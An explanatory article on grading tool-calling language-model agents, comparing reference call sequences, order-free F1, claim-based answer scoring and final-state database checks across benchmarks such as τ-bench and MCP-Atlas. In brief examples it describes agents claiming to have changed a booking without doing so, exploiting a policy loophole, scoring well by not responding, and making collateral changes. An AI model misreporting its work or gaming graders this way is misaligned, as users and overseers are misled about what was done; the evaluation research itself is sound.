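# Evaluating tool-calling language model agents without a fixed action sequence

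## What a tool-calling agent does, and why one reference sequence misjudges it

A tool-calling agent is a language model that carries out tasks by requesting functions that other software runs, such as looking up an order, moving a flight to another day or closing a support ticket. The model chooses which function to request and with what details, reads the result, and then chooses its next step. To find out whether an agent works, developers have to give it tasks and grade the results. A model that only answers questions can usually be graded against an answer key. Grading an agent is harder because a task may have one correct result and dozens of correct ways to reach it.

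An obvious way to grade an agent is to compare its steps with one correct list of steps. This works well for single-step tasks but badly for most others.

### The loop of calls and results

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its documentation page *How tool use works* that the model produces a structured request, ordinary code rather than the model carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request, known as a *tool call*, names one function and supplies its arguments. For example, it might name a function that fetches hotel bookings and give the number of the booking to fetch.

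OpenAI's guide *Function calling* splits the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call. The application runs the code, then sends the output to the model, which either writes a final answer or makes more calls. In long tasks, this loop repeats many times. On *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of work with maps and other geographic data, different models averaged between 13.6 and 28.5 calls per task.

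A *read call* only looks something up, while a *write call* changes stored records. Those records, along with any files and services the tools act on, make up the *state*. The type of call matters for grading because an unnecessary read call is usually harmless, but an unnecessary write call might cancel somebody's flight. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, gives the agent in its online shop seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not. The agent cannot see the database directly, so it can learn about orders and change them only through calls.

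The *trace* is the full record of one run: the messages, the tool calls, their results and the final answer. Many papers call it a trajectory, and some call it a transcript.

The tools are often on separate servers, which agents commonly reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents MCP as a replacement for the custom connection that each new data source used to need. A developer puts data or functions behind an MCP server, and any AI application that follows the standard can connect to it. MCP also suits test builders, who can run the servers themselves and fill them with records of invented customers.

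### A guest who wants a quiet room

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a small task from the company's ThinkingBox benchmark. A hotel guest writes to a support agent to ask for a quiet room for an upcoming booking, but doesn't give the booking reference or explain what they mean by quiet. A second language model plays the guest. This *simulated user* has the missing facts (the reference is BKG-44935348, and the room should be away from elevators and ice machines) and provides them when the agent asks. The agent then has to add the preference to the booking and close its support ticket.

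| Record | Before the run | Required after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Booking: `special_requests` | empty | Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines |
| Ticket: `status` | open | solved |
| Ticket: `resolution_action` | – | modification-completed |

The agent also has to warn the guest that the room preference is subject to availability, and these records don't show whether it did. There are many good ways to word the warning, so Microsoft uses a *model judge*, a language model that grades, to answer one yes-or-no question, whether the reply includes the warning.

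Suppose an engineer writes a test that requires exactly four calls, in this order: `get_booking`, `get_customer_profile`, `modify_booking`, `update_ticket`. Such a list is called a *reference sequence*. This one describes a good way to do the job, but Microsoft uses the test as an example of a brittle one.

One agent sensibly starts by opening the support ticket, but the run fails because of the extra read call. Another skips `get_customer_profile` because the lookup is redundant, and fails for making three calls where the test requires four. In both runs, the booking carries the right request and the ticket is solved. Microsoft also mentions an agent that repeats a lookup after a temporary error, as most engineers would want it to.

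Now suppose an agent asks for the booking reference, checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but never makes the write call. The `special_requests` field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. The conversation doesn't show the error, so a grader that reads only the final reply may well pass the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent can write that it has booked a seat, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

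The four-call test does fail this run, since `modify_booking` never appears in it. But the test compares only function names, so an agent that added the quiet room to a stranger's booking would produce the same four names in the same order and pass. Comparing the arguments as well would catch the wrong booking. It would still miss a call that had the right arguments but returned an error, because a list of calls records what the agent requested, not the result.

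Microsoft's own test is a *final-state check*, meaning it examines the records after the run. Both unusual but correct runs pass, and the run with the empty field fails.

Listing every acceptable sequence would let the engineer keep the sequence test, and it might be feasible for four calls, but the list grows quickly. Four independent lookups can come in 24 orders and six in 720, before counting optional lookups or retries. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, points to independent read calls as a typical source of this variety. It also notes that arguments such as `limit`, which caps how many results a search returns, can differ between equally valid runs. *GISAgentBench* adds the choice between interchangeable operations. A proper measure of the path would need a definition of when two traces are equivalent, which *GISAgentBench* leaves to future work.

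Anthropic reaches the same view from practice, calling checks on the order of tool calls "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Order sometimes matters. An agent that changes a booking before looking it up is guessing, and a company may require its agent to get the customer's consent before making a change. But a reference sequence enforces every accidental feature of one solution along with the few that matter.

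### Where the matching of calls came from

Early benchmarks had good reasons to compare calls. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built 73 working tools and paid computer science students about $8 a dialogue to annotate the right calls. They kept 314 dialogues with 753 calls. A model's call counted as correct if it made the same database query or change as the annotated call and returned the same result, which is more forgiving than comparing text. Most of the work was also simple, with 363 turns in the test set involving a single call and 122 involving several. For the hardest tasks, annotators wrote out a chain of calls. *API-Bank* lists wrong sequencing among the errors that can leave a user's request unmet. Order matters when one call needs the output of another, but much less for two unrelated lookups.

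*Gorilla* (2023), an earlier project by the team behind the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, parses the model's call into a syntax tree, with the function and its arguments as branches. The grader then checks whether that tree fits inside the tree of a reference call, so stray spaces and similar typing differences don't affect the result. A call that fits no known function counts as a hallucination, meaning that the model has invented a tool. *Gorilla* states that it considers only one call at a time.

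Patil, Mao and colleagues made syntax matching a standard tool with the benchmark they describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Their checker inspects the structure of each call without running the tool, so the benchmark can cover thousands of functions without anyone having to maintain thousands of live services or worry about outages during a test. The method also has little room for error when a task needs only a single call, because there are no steps to reorder and no alternative route. If a user asks for the weather in Oslo and one tool reports the weather, the request almost determines the call.

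ToolBench never graded runs against a reference sequence, although surveys tend to group it with benchmarks that did. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, collected 16,464 real web functions, whose behaviour changed over time, and set tasks that could combine several of them. They judged it "infeasible" to write down one fixed solution path per task, since the number of possible paths was unlimited. Instead, ChatGPT judged whether a run had completed the instruction and which of two runs was better. It agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of completion judgements and 80.3% of preference judgements. So by the middle of 2023 researchers had already seen the problem with reference sequences, and had accepted a grader that sometimes disagreed with people in order to avoid it.

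The Berkeley leaderboard has since changed as well, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes the current version. It still uses syntax trees to grade single-turn tasks. In tasks with several turns, the grader checks both the state and the model's response after every turn, and one failed check fails the whole task. The model no longer has to follow a fixed list of calls, but the state must be correct at the end of each turn, not only at the end of the run.

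Graders that evaluate the whole trace have been slower to move beyond a single reference path. *DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents stage by stage, finds that they still rely mostly on one.

### Two kinds of error, and two questions

A grader makes a *false fail* when it fails correct work, as the four-call test does with the agent that opens the ticket first. It makes a *false pass* when it passes incorrect work, as a reader of final replies does when the `special_requests` field is empty. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) call these errors false negatives and false positives. They compared the verdicts of four tool-calling benchmarks with those of experts who had read the traces, and found both kinds of error. One cause is "trajectory lock-in", the attachment to a single path.

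The two errors push a benchmark's score in opposite directions, so they can cancel out and leave a believable average even when many verdicts are wrong. Some false passes are also easy to overlook. The Berkeley leaderboard includes tasks in which the model should call no tool, and its grader checks only that no call was made, so a model that never responds does well on them.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a grader's verdict is mistaken. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after using a loophole in the policy to get the customer a better result. Anthropic treats this as a limitation of the test, but an airline might disagree, and the grader can only apply its designers' definition of success.

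False fails do more damage when developers use the grader for training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt, so a false fail steers it away from something that worked. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring such attempts, reports that scores based on a reference path collapse as tasks chain more calls together, because they penalise valid alternatives. Scores based only on the outcome also failed in those experiments, because they give every failed attempt the same mark and the model learns little from its mistakes. *TIER* therefore uses no reference path and scores whether calls are well formed, whether they run successfully, and whether the answer is correct. *EnvFactory* compromises by using a weighted mix of resemblance to the reference calls and equivalence of the final state, minus a penalty for needlessly long runs.

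That disagreement is partly about what the score is for. An evaluation can be used to determine whether the agent succeeded or to find where a failed agent went wrong. For the quiet room, the records show whether the agent succeeded, but not why a field is empty. The agent may never have tried to change the booking, or it may have tried, received an error and ignored it, and only the trace shows which happened. Microsoft therefore uses checks on the records to decide the verdict and the trace to diagnose failures. Anthropic recommends reading traces partly because they also show when the grader, rather than the agent, was at fault.

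Comparing an agent's actions with a reference can still help diagnose its errors. On *GISAgentBench*, agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks exactly. Together, these figures suggest that the agents mostly knew which operations to perform but got the details wrong. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated across models, so either would have ranked the models in much the same way. But treating the share of required operations performed as a success rate would greatly overstate how good even the best model is.

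Grading one run gives weak evidence about an agent, because language models generate text partly at random. The same agent may update the booking on one attempt and fail to on the next. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where people expect the agent to get it right every time.

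## Scoring the calls without their order, and the answer by its claims

The smallest change to grading against a reference sequence is to compare the agent's calls with the reference calls and ignore their order. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes a pass-or-fail version called any-order match. A run scores 1 if it includes every call in the reference, in any order and with any number of extra calls, and 0 if it misses one.

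A graded score gives more information about near misses. *Precision* is the share of the agent's calls that are also in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's calls that the agent made. Each is easy to inflate on its own. An agent that calls every available tool gets perfect recall, and an agent that makes a single safe call gets perfect precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two into *F1*:

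F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Suppose the reference has 4 calls and an agent calls each of the 40 available tools once. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1. The average of the two is 0.55, but the F1 is only 0.18.

The table below gives F1 scores, computed from tool names alone, for five runs of Microsoft's quiet-room task. The reference calls are `get_booking`, `get_customer_profile`, `modify_booking` and `update_ticket`.

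| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 | Request on the right booking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the ticket instead of the customer profile | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Opens the ticket as well as the profile | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Skips the profile | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Never changes the booking | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | No |
| Uses all four tools, but on the wrong booking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

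F1 gives the lowest score to the agent that swaps one lookup for another, even though it does everything the guest asked, and a perfect score to the agent that adds the request to a stranger's booking. Moving the pass mark can't fix this, because the ranking is wrong. F1 gives every call equal weight, so a redundant lookup counts as much as the write call on which the whole task depends, as the two runs at 0.86 show.

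Graders also have to decide how to count repeated calls. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, computes F1 both over a set, where each tool counts once, and over a "bag", where every call counts. If a customer wants three bookings changed and the agent changes only one, the two missing calls lower the bag score but not the set score. However, the bag score also falls when the agent sensibly retries a call after a temporary error, because the retry counts as a surplus call.

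Once every call counts, the grader needs a rule for pairing the agent's calls with those in the reference. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, looks for the pairing with the most matches. A grader that instead takes the first match for each call can fail a correct run. Suppose the reference contains one hotel search in any city and one in Oslo, and the agent searches Oslo and then Bergen. If the grader pairs the Oslo search with the any-city entry, the Bergen search can't match the remaining Oslo entry.

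### Interchangeable tools

The unfair 0.75 in the table comes from treating two equally good lookups as different. An *equivalence set* solves this by grouping tools that count as interchangeable for one purpose. If the ticket lookup and `get_customer_profile` were in one set, that run would score 1.0. Some graders that check for required effects along the way use equivalence sets too.

In *ETOM*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around such groups, which they call "equal function sets". They collected 2,375 tools on 491 MCP servers from a public registry. To find tools that do the same job, they picked out pairs with very similar descriptions and had a language model judge whether each pair was equivalent. Software then merged equivalent pairs that shared a tool, giving 145 candidate sets. Merging is risky because if tool A matches B and B matches C, then A and C end up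 in the same set even if the model never compared them.

Dong and colleagues also worked from requests to tools, which should catch some of these mistakes. For each user request, a model selected the tools that could fulfil it from the ten most relevant, and people examined the unclear cases. Only 95 sets remained. One of the original candidates had combined the note-listing tools of Notion and HackMD. Their descriptions were similar, but a list from Notion is no use to someone who asks for documents in HackMD, so the reviewers dropped the Notion tool and put two HackMD tools in a set instead. A set that works for one request may therefore be wrong for another.

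*ETOM* has five levels of difficulty. The last column of this table gives the best result that any combination of model and software achieved.

| Level | What the agent must do | Tasks | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the right tool for an explicit request | 781 | Exact match | 80.7% |
| 2 | Choose a tool when several may do | 773 | Match with any tool in the set | 60.2% |
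| 3 | Chain tools on one server | 327 | F1 | 82.6% |
| 4 | Chain tools across servers | 103 | F1 | 55.1% |
| 5 | Recognise that no tool can do the job | 91 | Exact refusal | 81.3% |

These results cover GPT-4.1 and several small open models, so they are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, but they do show how the measures behave. One small model's F1 fell from 70.2% on two-step tasks to 43.1% on seven-step tasks. In a different setup, the same model correctly refused 72.5% of the impossible requests but scored only 6.7% at level 4. A good refusal score may therefore have little to do with whether a model knows what the tools can do.

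*ETOM* simulates its tools instead of running them, so that other researchers can repeat the tests without accounts on hundreds of services. Dong and colleagues describe the benchmark mainly as a test of planning. Its scores compare the tools an agent calls but not the arguments it passes to them, so an agent that called the right tool with the wrong booking details would still score well.

### Flexible arguments and necessary order

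If the grader also compares arguments, F1 for the run on the wrong booking drops from 1.0 to 0.5. The agent uses the wrong number both to look up the booking and to change it, so only two of its four calls match. But exact comparison also causes false fails, because one agent may write "away from elevators" in the request field where another writes "not near the lifts".

*ToolLIFT* (2026), a method for planning tool use, checks runs in stages. A rule checker passes a run if every reference call matches a call in the run with the same tool and the same required arguments, ignoring differences in number format. It fails a run if a required tool is missing, or if an argument comes from the wrong kind of source, such as the user's message instead of an earlier result. A language model then judges the runs that the rules can't settle, where a value may be right but worded differently. This brings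 back some of the uncertainty of a model judge, but only for those runs.

Ignoring order altogether is also wrong for some tasks. *ParaAgent* (2026), a method for training agents to make several calls at once, includes a test of when order is necessary. One call must wait for another if it needs a value that only the earlier call can supply, or something that the earlier call creates or changes. If the agent could make the later call from the user's request alone, the usual order is unnecessary.

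In the quiet-room task, the guest supplies the booking reference, so the agent can look up the booking and the ticket in either order. The profile lookup has to come after the booking lookup if it needs a customer number that appears only in the booking record. A rule that fixes the order of some steps but not others is called a *partial order*.

Some order measures penalise harmless reordering. *GRAFT* (2026), another planning method, avoids this by reporting F1 alongside a check on whether the dependencies between tools allow each tool to follow the one before it. A run can pass that check without resembling the reference. *SkillGraph* (2026), which recommends sequences of tools, instead takes the tools that a run shares with the reference and counts how many pairs are in the same order. This is less strict than comparing whole sequences, but it still penalises an agent for swapping two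 independent lookups.

*AuditKIT* compares which calls the agent sends together. Sending a call before its input exists is an error. Making independent calls one at a time usually just takes longer, and *AuditKIT* warns that a low score for doing so doesn't mean the task failed. Test writers can also list several acceptable routes, and the toolkit grades each run against the closest one, but someone still has to think of those routes.

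### Grading the answer by its claims

Equivalence sets and partial orders make a list of calls more flexible, but a run can still lose marks for departing from the list. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) instead scores only the agent's final written answer, using tasks that require the agent to look up information.

Experts wrote and checked the 1,000 tasks, spending an average of 4.6 hours on each. The agent works with 36 real MCP servers that provide 220 tools in total, so it encounters real rate limits and error messages. Each task offers 6 to 37 tools, but the agent needs only 2 to 8 of them. The others are *distractors*, which look plausible but don't help. The requests never name a tool or a server, and 98.6% of the tasks require at least two servers.

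In one task, a user researching advertising wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman. The user also wants the start date and locality of their own most engaging campaign from 2015 to 2023. The reference sequence has three calls: a search for the paper, a search in Notion for the advertising database, and a query to that database. The distractors include tools for reading Slack messages and looking up internet domains.

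Bandi and colleagues split the correct answer into five *claims*, statements that a grader can check one at a time. Two give the paper's title and abstract. The third is that three campaigns tie for first place with an engagement rate of 15%, and the last two give the dates and localities of those campaigns. Tasks in the benchmark have 4.7 claims on average.

A model judge reads the agent's answer once for each claim and gives 1 point if the answer fully covers it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the task's *coverage*, and a run passes if its coverage is at least 0.75. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, describes two models' runs on the advertising task. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in an unrelated store of company data, reported that there were none, and failed with a coverage of 0.4. GPT-5 passed with a coverage of 1. It presented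 one campaign as the winner and mentioned the tie in a note at the end, which was enough to satisfy the claims.

Either model could have queried Notion first or searched several times without losing points. The reference sequence served only to show that the task was solvable and required tools, and to help diagnose failures.

The pass mark is fairly lenient. An answer to the advertising task could get one claim completely wrong and still pass with a score of 0.8. Raising the mark to 0.9 would cut the pass rate of Meta's Muse Spark from 82.2% to 71.2%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 75.3% to 56.4%. The judge also accepts most numbers within 5% of the correct value, and an answer loses no points for a false statement about something no claim covers.

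The choice of judge makes a smaller difference. Bandi and colleagues graded every run with three models, and each agent's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points across them. Claude Opus 4.7 came second under one judge and fifth under another, so small gaps near the top of the ranking are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

In that May 2026 study, Muse Spark had the highest pass rate of the 20 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 40.2%. By late October, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 88.1% on Scale AI's leaderboard, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 85.8%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Half of the tasks are public, which could help developers prepare for them. In the May study, nearly all models did better on the public half, and OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on it on average. Bandi and colleagues treat these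 gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the models had memorised answers.

### Why the answers were wrong

After a run fails, a model judge compares its trace with the reference sequence and chooses the main cause from 11 categories. It is instructed to treat the reference as one sufficient route and not to penalise others. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may still favour the route the task's author had in mind. The table gives the categories' shares of the roughly 6,900 failures in the May study.

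| Family | Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Called no tools | 10.5% |
| Tool calls | Could not recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Tool calls | Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Tool calls | Gave wrong or missing arguments | 6.9% |
| Cognitive | Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Cognitive | Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Cognitive | Combined results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Cognitive | Misread a result | 7.6% |
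| Cognitive | Stated a fact that no tool returned | 4.1% |
| Cognitive | Reasoned wrongly from correct data | 4.1% |
| Cognitive | Ignored a condition in the request | 1.7% |

Altogether, 63.3% of the failures were "cognitive", meaning they came from how the agent understood the task or used what it had found. Nearly a quarter of the failures came from misreading results, combining them wrongly or reasoning badly about them. Scores based on calls can miss these errors, because an agent can make them after calling exactly the right tools.

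The mix of failures differs widely between models. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool calls in 40.1% of its failed runs, although every task required outside information. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures, while its successor, Opus 4.7, did so in only 3.8%. As a share of all tasks, these early stops fell from about 8% to less than 1%. The pass rate rose only from 76.8% to 79.1%, however, because other failures became more common. Errors in combining results, for example, rose from about 2% of tasks to 5%. Bandi and colleagues suggest that newer agents persist long enough to collect the evidence but then make mistakes in using it.

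### The case for checking the calls

He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRAJECT-Bench* that benchmarks rely too heavily on final answers. A developer can't tell from a wrong answer whether the agent chose the wrong tool, filled in the wrong arguments or made its calls in the wrong order. A right answer can also mislead, since a model may call the wrong tools and still give a fact it remembers from training. *MCP-Atlas* reduces this problem by choosing questions that require tools, but its pass rate includes no check that the answer came from the tools.

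*TRAJECT-Bench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 1,228 tools and 5,670 requests across ten fields, including travel, finance and music. Its tasks are either parallel, where no call depends on another, or sequential, where each step uses the output of an earlier one. The parallel requests come in a simple version that states what the user wants and a hard version that only implies it, for example by asking for hotels with a "good record" rather than hotels sorted by review score.

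*Exact match* requires the agent to choose all the tools in the reference and no others. *Inclusion* is the same as recall. A separate measure compares the arguments, and a model judge compares the final answer with the correct one. Here are the results for four of the ten models on parallel tasks.

| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Correct answers, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
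| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |

On hard requests, the weaker models found more than half of the necessary tools but rarely the exact set. Scores also fell as tasks needed more tools, most steeply between three and five. He and colleagues read the failed runs and found that some models confused similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music. Other models chose a tool by its description and overlooked the arguments it needed. Some made unnecessary calls. Asked for airport information in Zurich, one model also fetched a list of all airport codes.

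These scores mostly measure plans. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that in *TRAJECT-Bench* a model mainly predicts its calls all at once, given descriptions of all the tools. Letting the model work in a loop can improve its score. When Claude 3.7 could see the results of its calls and search for new tools at each step, its exact match on hard requests rose from 13.5% to 29.6%.

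*TRAJECT-Bench* stores the calls for parallel tasks as unordered sets, so it doesn't need a single correct order for them. For sequential tasks, it enforces an order that the data require. But exact match still needs a single correct set of tools. He and colleagues made this more reasonable by removing duplicates, so if several tools searched for flights, they kept only one. Dong and colleagues kept overlapping tools and worked out which were interchangeable. Removing duplicates is simpler, but it also removes a choice that agents face in real collections of tools, and it doesn't help with optional calls. The model that fetched the extra airport codes would fail exact match even if its answer about Zurich was perfect.

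The published figures give a rough estimate of how often this happens. GPT-5 mini answered 38.0% of the hard requests correctly but matched the reference tools on only 15.5%, so on at least 22.5% of the requests it reached the right answer with a different set of tools. All ten models had more correct answers than exact matches on parallel tasks, in both the simple and the hard versions. Some of the runs with a correct answer but no exact match may be false fails, where the agent made a harmless extra call, and others may be the lucky answers that worry He and colleagues.

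Ratings from a model judge give their side some support. The judge rated how well each set of calls would solve the request, without relying on a reference. GPT-5 mini averaged only 1.7 on hard requests, while Claude 4 averaged 8.5 on simple ones. If most of GPT-5 mini's unmatched runs had been sound alternatives, the judge should have rated them higher. This is suggestive at best, because similar averages from the judge and exact match don't show that the two agreed about individual runs.

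Choosing the right tools doesn't guarantee a right answer. On sequential tasks, o4-mini matched the reference tools in 78.9% of cases and answered correctly in 76.1%, so at least a few runs with the right tools ended in wrong answers.

### Right calls, unfinished work

Comparing calls is most useful when developers look at the mismatches rather than the score. In the quiet-room table, the agent that skipped the profile and the agent that never changed the booking both scored 0.86, but the list of missing calls shows `get_customer_profile` for the first and `modify_booking` for the second. A list of wrongly chosen tools can also show developers which two descriptions the model keeps confusing.

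But *AuditKIT* warns that an agent whose calls match the expected ones may still not have used the results. Checking the claims in its answer can reveal this failure when the user wants information, because the answer is then all the agent has to produce.

Scoring the answer by its claims works less well when the user wants something changed, as in the quiet-room task, because the reply may report a change that the agent never made. In that task, the grader has to check the booking itself.

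## Checking the final state

The best-known final-state check is the one in τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues built around the customers of an online shop and an airline.

### How τ-bench grades a run

Every task includes two texts that the agent never sees. One gives the simulated user an identity and a goal. The other is the answer key, which lists the write calls a correct agent would make and, for some tasks, facts the agent has to tell the user. Read calls don't count, so the agent can look things up any number of times.

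The grader works in four steps:

1. It applies the write calls in the key to a fresh copy of the starting database. The result is the goal database.
2. When the simulated user ends the conversation, it compares the agent's database with the goal database. The action score is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they differ anywhere.
3. It searches the agent's messages for the required facts. The output score is 1 if all of them appear and 0 if any is missing.
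4. It multiplies the action score by the output score, so a run passes only if both are 1.

In one of the shop's tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange for each delivered order, so she can't do both. Her instruction for this case is that she prefers whichever option saves her more money and wants to know the savings either way. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and exchanging the furniture saves $41.64.

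The agent passes if its only write call returns the bottle for a refund to Mei's credit card and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". If it exchanges the furniture instead, the databases differ and the action score is 0. If it returns the bottle but mentions only the refund, the action score is 1 and the output score is 0, so the run fails.

The search for facts is a plain text match, so it is fast but crude. An agent that confused the two amounts and told Mei the exchange would save her $54.04 would still pass this check, because both numbers would appear in its messages. An agent that rounded the refund to "about $54" would fail.

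The database comparison can also catch some violations of the company's policy. The tools enforce part of the policy, for example by returning an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. When it books a flight, it has to work out from the passenger's membership and cabin class how many bags to charge for. If it enters the wrong number, the booking differs from the one in the goal database.

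### One correct outcome per task

Comparing the agent's final database with a single goal state works only if the task has one correct result. If Mei's instruction didn't say which option she preferred, the simulated user might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next. The agent could carry out the user's choice perfectly in both runs, but one would be marked as a failure. Yao and colleagues give the example of a missing payment preference, which would have the same effect.

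They therefore drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trace and revised the wording until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks that it rarely or never solved. Because of this initial work, nobody has to judge the runs afterwards.

However, the requirement rules out many ordinary requests. If a traveller would be happy with any morning flight to Chicago, several outcomes are acceptable, but a grader with one goal database would reject all but one of them. The goal database is still a reference answer, because the agent can choose its actions but must reach one specified final state.

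An agent can also fail because the simulated user makes a mistake. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of 40% for the simulated user in the original shop tasks, with critical errors in 12%. The answer key may be wrong too. A Princeton leaderboard page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

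Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. Their example is an agent that returns the bottle without first getting the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires. The final database is the same whether or not the agent asked.

### From τ-bench to its successors

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached the right outcome in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its chance of solving the same shop task eight times in a row was only about 25%.

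Barres and colleagues kept the database and message checks for the shop and the airline. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which uses the benchmark, likewise requires a task in those two domains to pass both checks. Barres and colleagues also added a telecom domain, which is graded differently. In this domain, the simulated user has a simulated phone and tools for actions such as turning off airplane mode, and the agent has to guide the user through the repair.

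Each telecom task combines small faults. For every fault, the builders wrote a function that causes it, another that fixes it, and an *assertion*, a condition that must be true at the end, such as the phone having service. They used a program to check that each task's assertions hold after all the fixes and that the task isn't solved any earlier. This gave them 2,285 tasks, of which they chose 114 for the main test.

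The telecom grader uses only the assertions, which makes it more forgiving than a comparison of whole databases. Suppose the customer's only problem is that airplane mode is on, and the agent turns it off but also turns on international roaming. The phone now has service, so the run passes a test that checks only for service. An unnecessary change like this would fail the run under the shop's grading rule.

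In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and GPT-4.1 34%. Scores have since risen steeply. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026) collected the following τ²-bench results in *StateForge*, which presents a method for generating training tasks for agents. They ran the Qwen and StateForge models themselves and took the other scores from published reports.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
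|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 79.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.5% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 73.8% | 76.5% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.0% | 77.2% | 100.0% |
| StateForge-9B | 84.0% | 91.2% | 100.0% |

The three commercial models are about a year old, so the table doesn't show the best that agents can do now. Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, solved all the telecom tasks, so those tasks have become too easy to be useful for comparing good models.

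The newest domain, a simulated bank, is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) includes 97 tasks and 698 documents describing the bank's products, rules and procedures. The agent starts with 14 tools and has to read the documents to learn about up to 51 others. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that follows the request leaves the database in the wrong state.

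GPT-5.2 scored highest in the original study, completing 25.5% of runs correctly. No model had more than a 13.4% chance of solving a task in all four of four attempts. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the necessary documents, the best score rose only to 39.7%, for Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, has since put the remaining room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%.

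A database comparison does not measure the effort behind a result. With one search method, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long. A customer would notice the extra time, but both agents would get the same mark.

The same grading works for spoken conversations. According to Sierra's announcement *τ³-Bench*, text agents that reason before answering succeed about 85% of the time, while voice agents succeed 31% to 51% of the time with clear audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. Often the agent mishears a letter in a name or email address, so it can't verify the caller and never changes a record. The release also corrected many of the older tasks.

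### Listing what changed

Comparing the whole final database with a goal database shows only whether they match. A *state diff* lists every record that the run added, deleted or changed, so test writers can set conditions on those changes. For example, they can require that the agent book exactly one of three suitable flights, which a single goal database can't express.

AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, was an early benchmark to use this approach. Its assertions check the lasting effects of a run, so different solutions can pass. It also detects unexpected modifications, or *collateral damage*, as Fei and colleagues note. For example, an agent might pay the right bill as the user asked but also delete an unrelated message, and the user may not discover the loss for weeks.

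Building such a world takes a lot of work. AppWorld took 14 months and required about 60,000 lines of code for the simulated apps, 40,000 for the benchmark, and some 1,800 unit tests, according to its own figures, cited by Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) applied state diffs to office software. They built working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar and set 224 tasks in them. Language models drafted the tasks and assertions, and people reviewed them. The agents write short programs that call the services instead of choosing from a list of tools, but grading depends only on the records.

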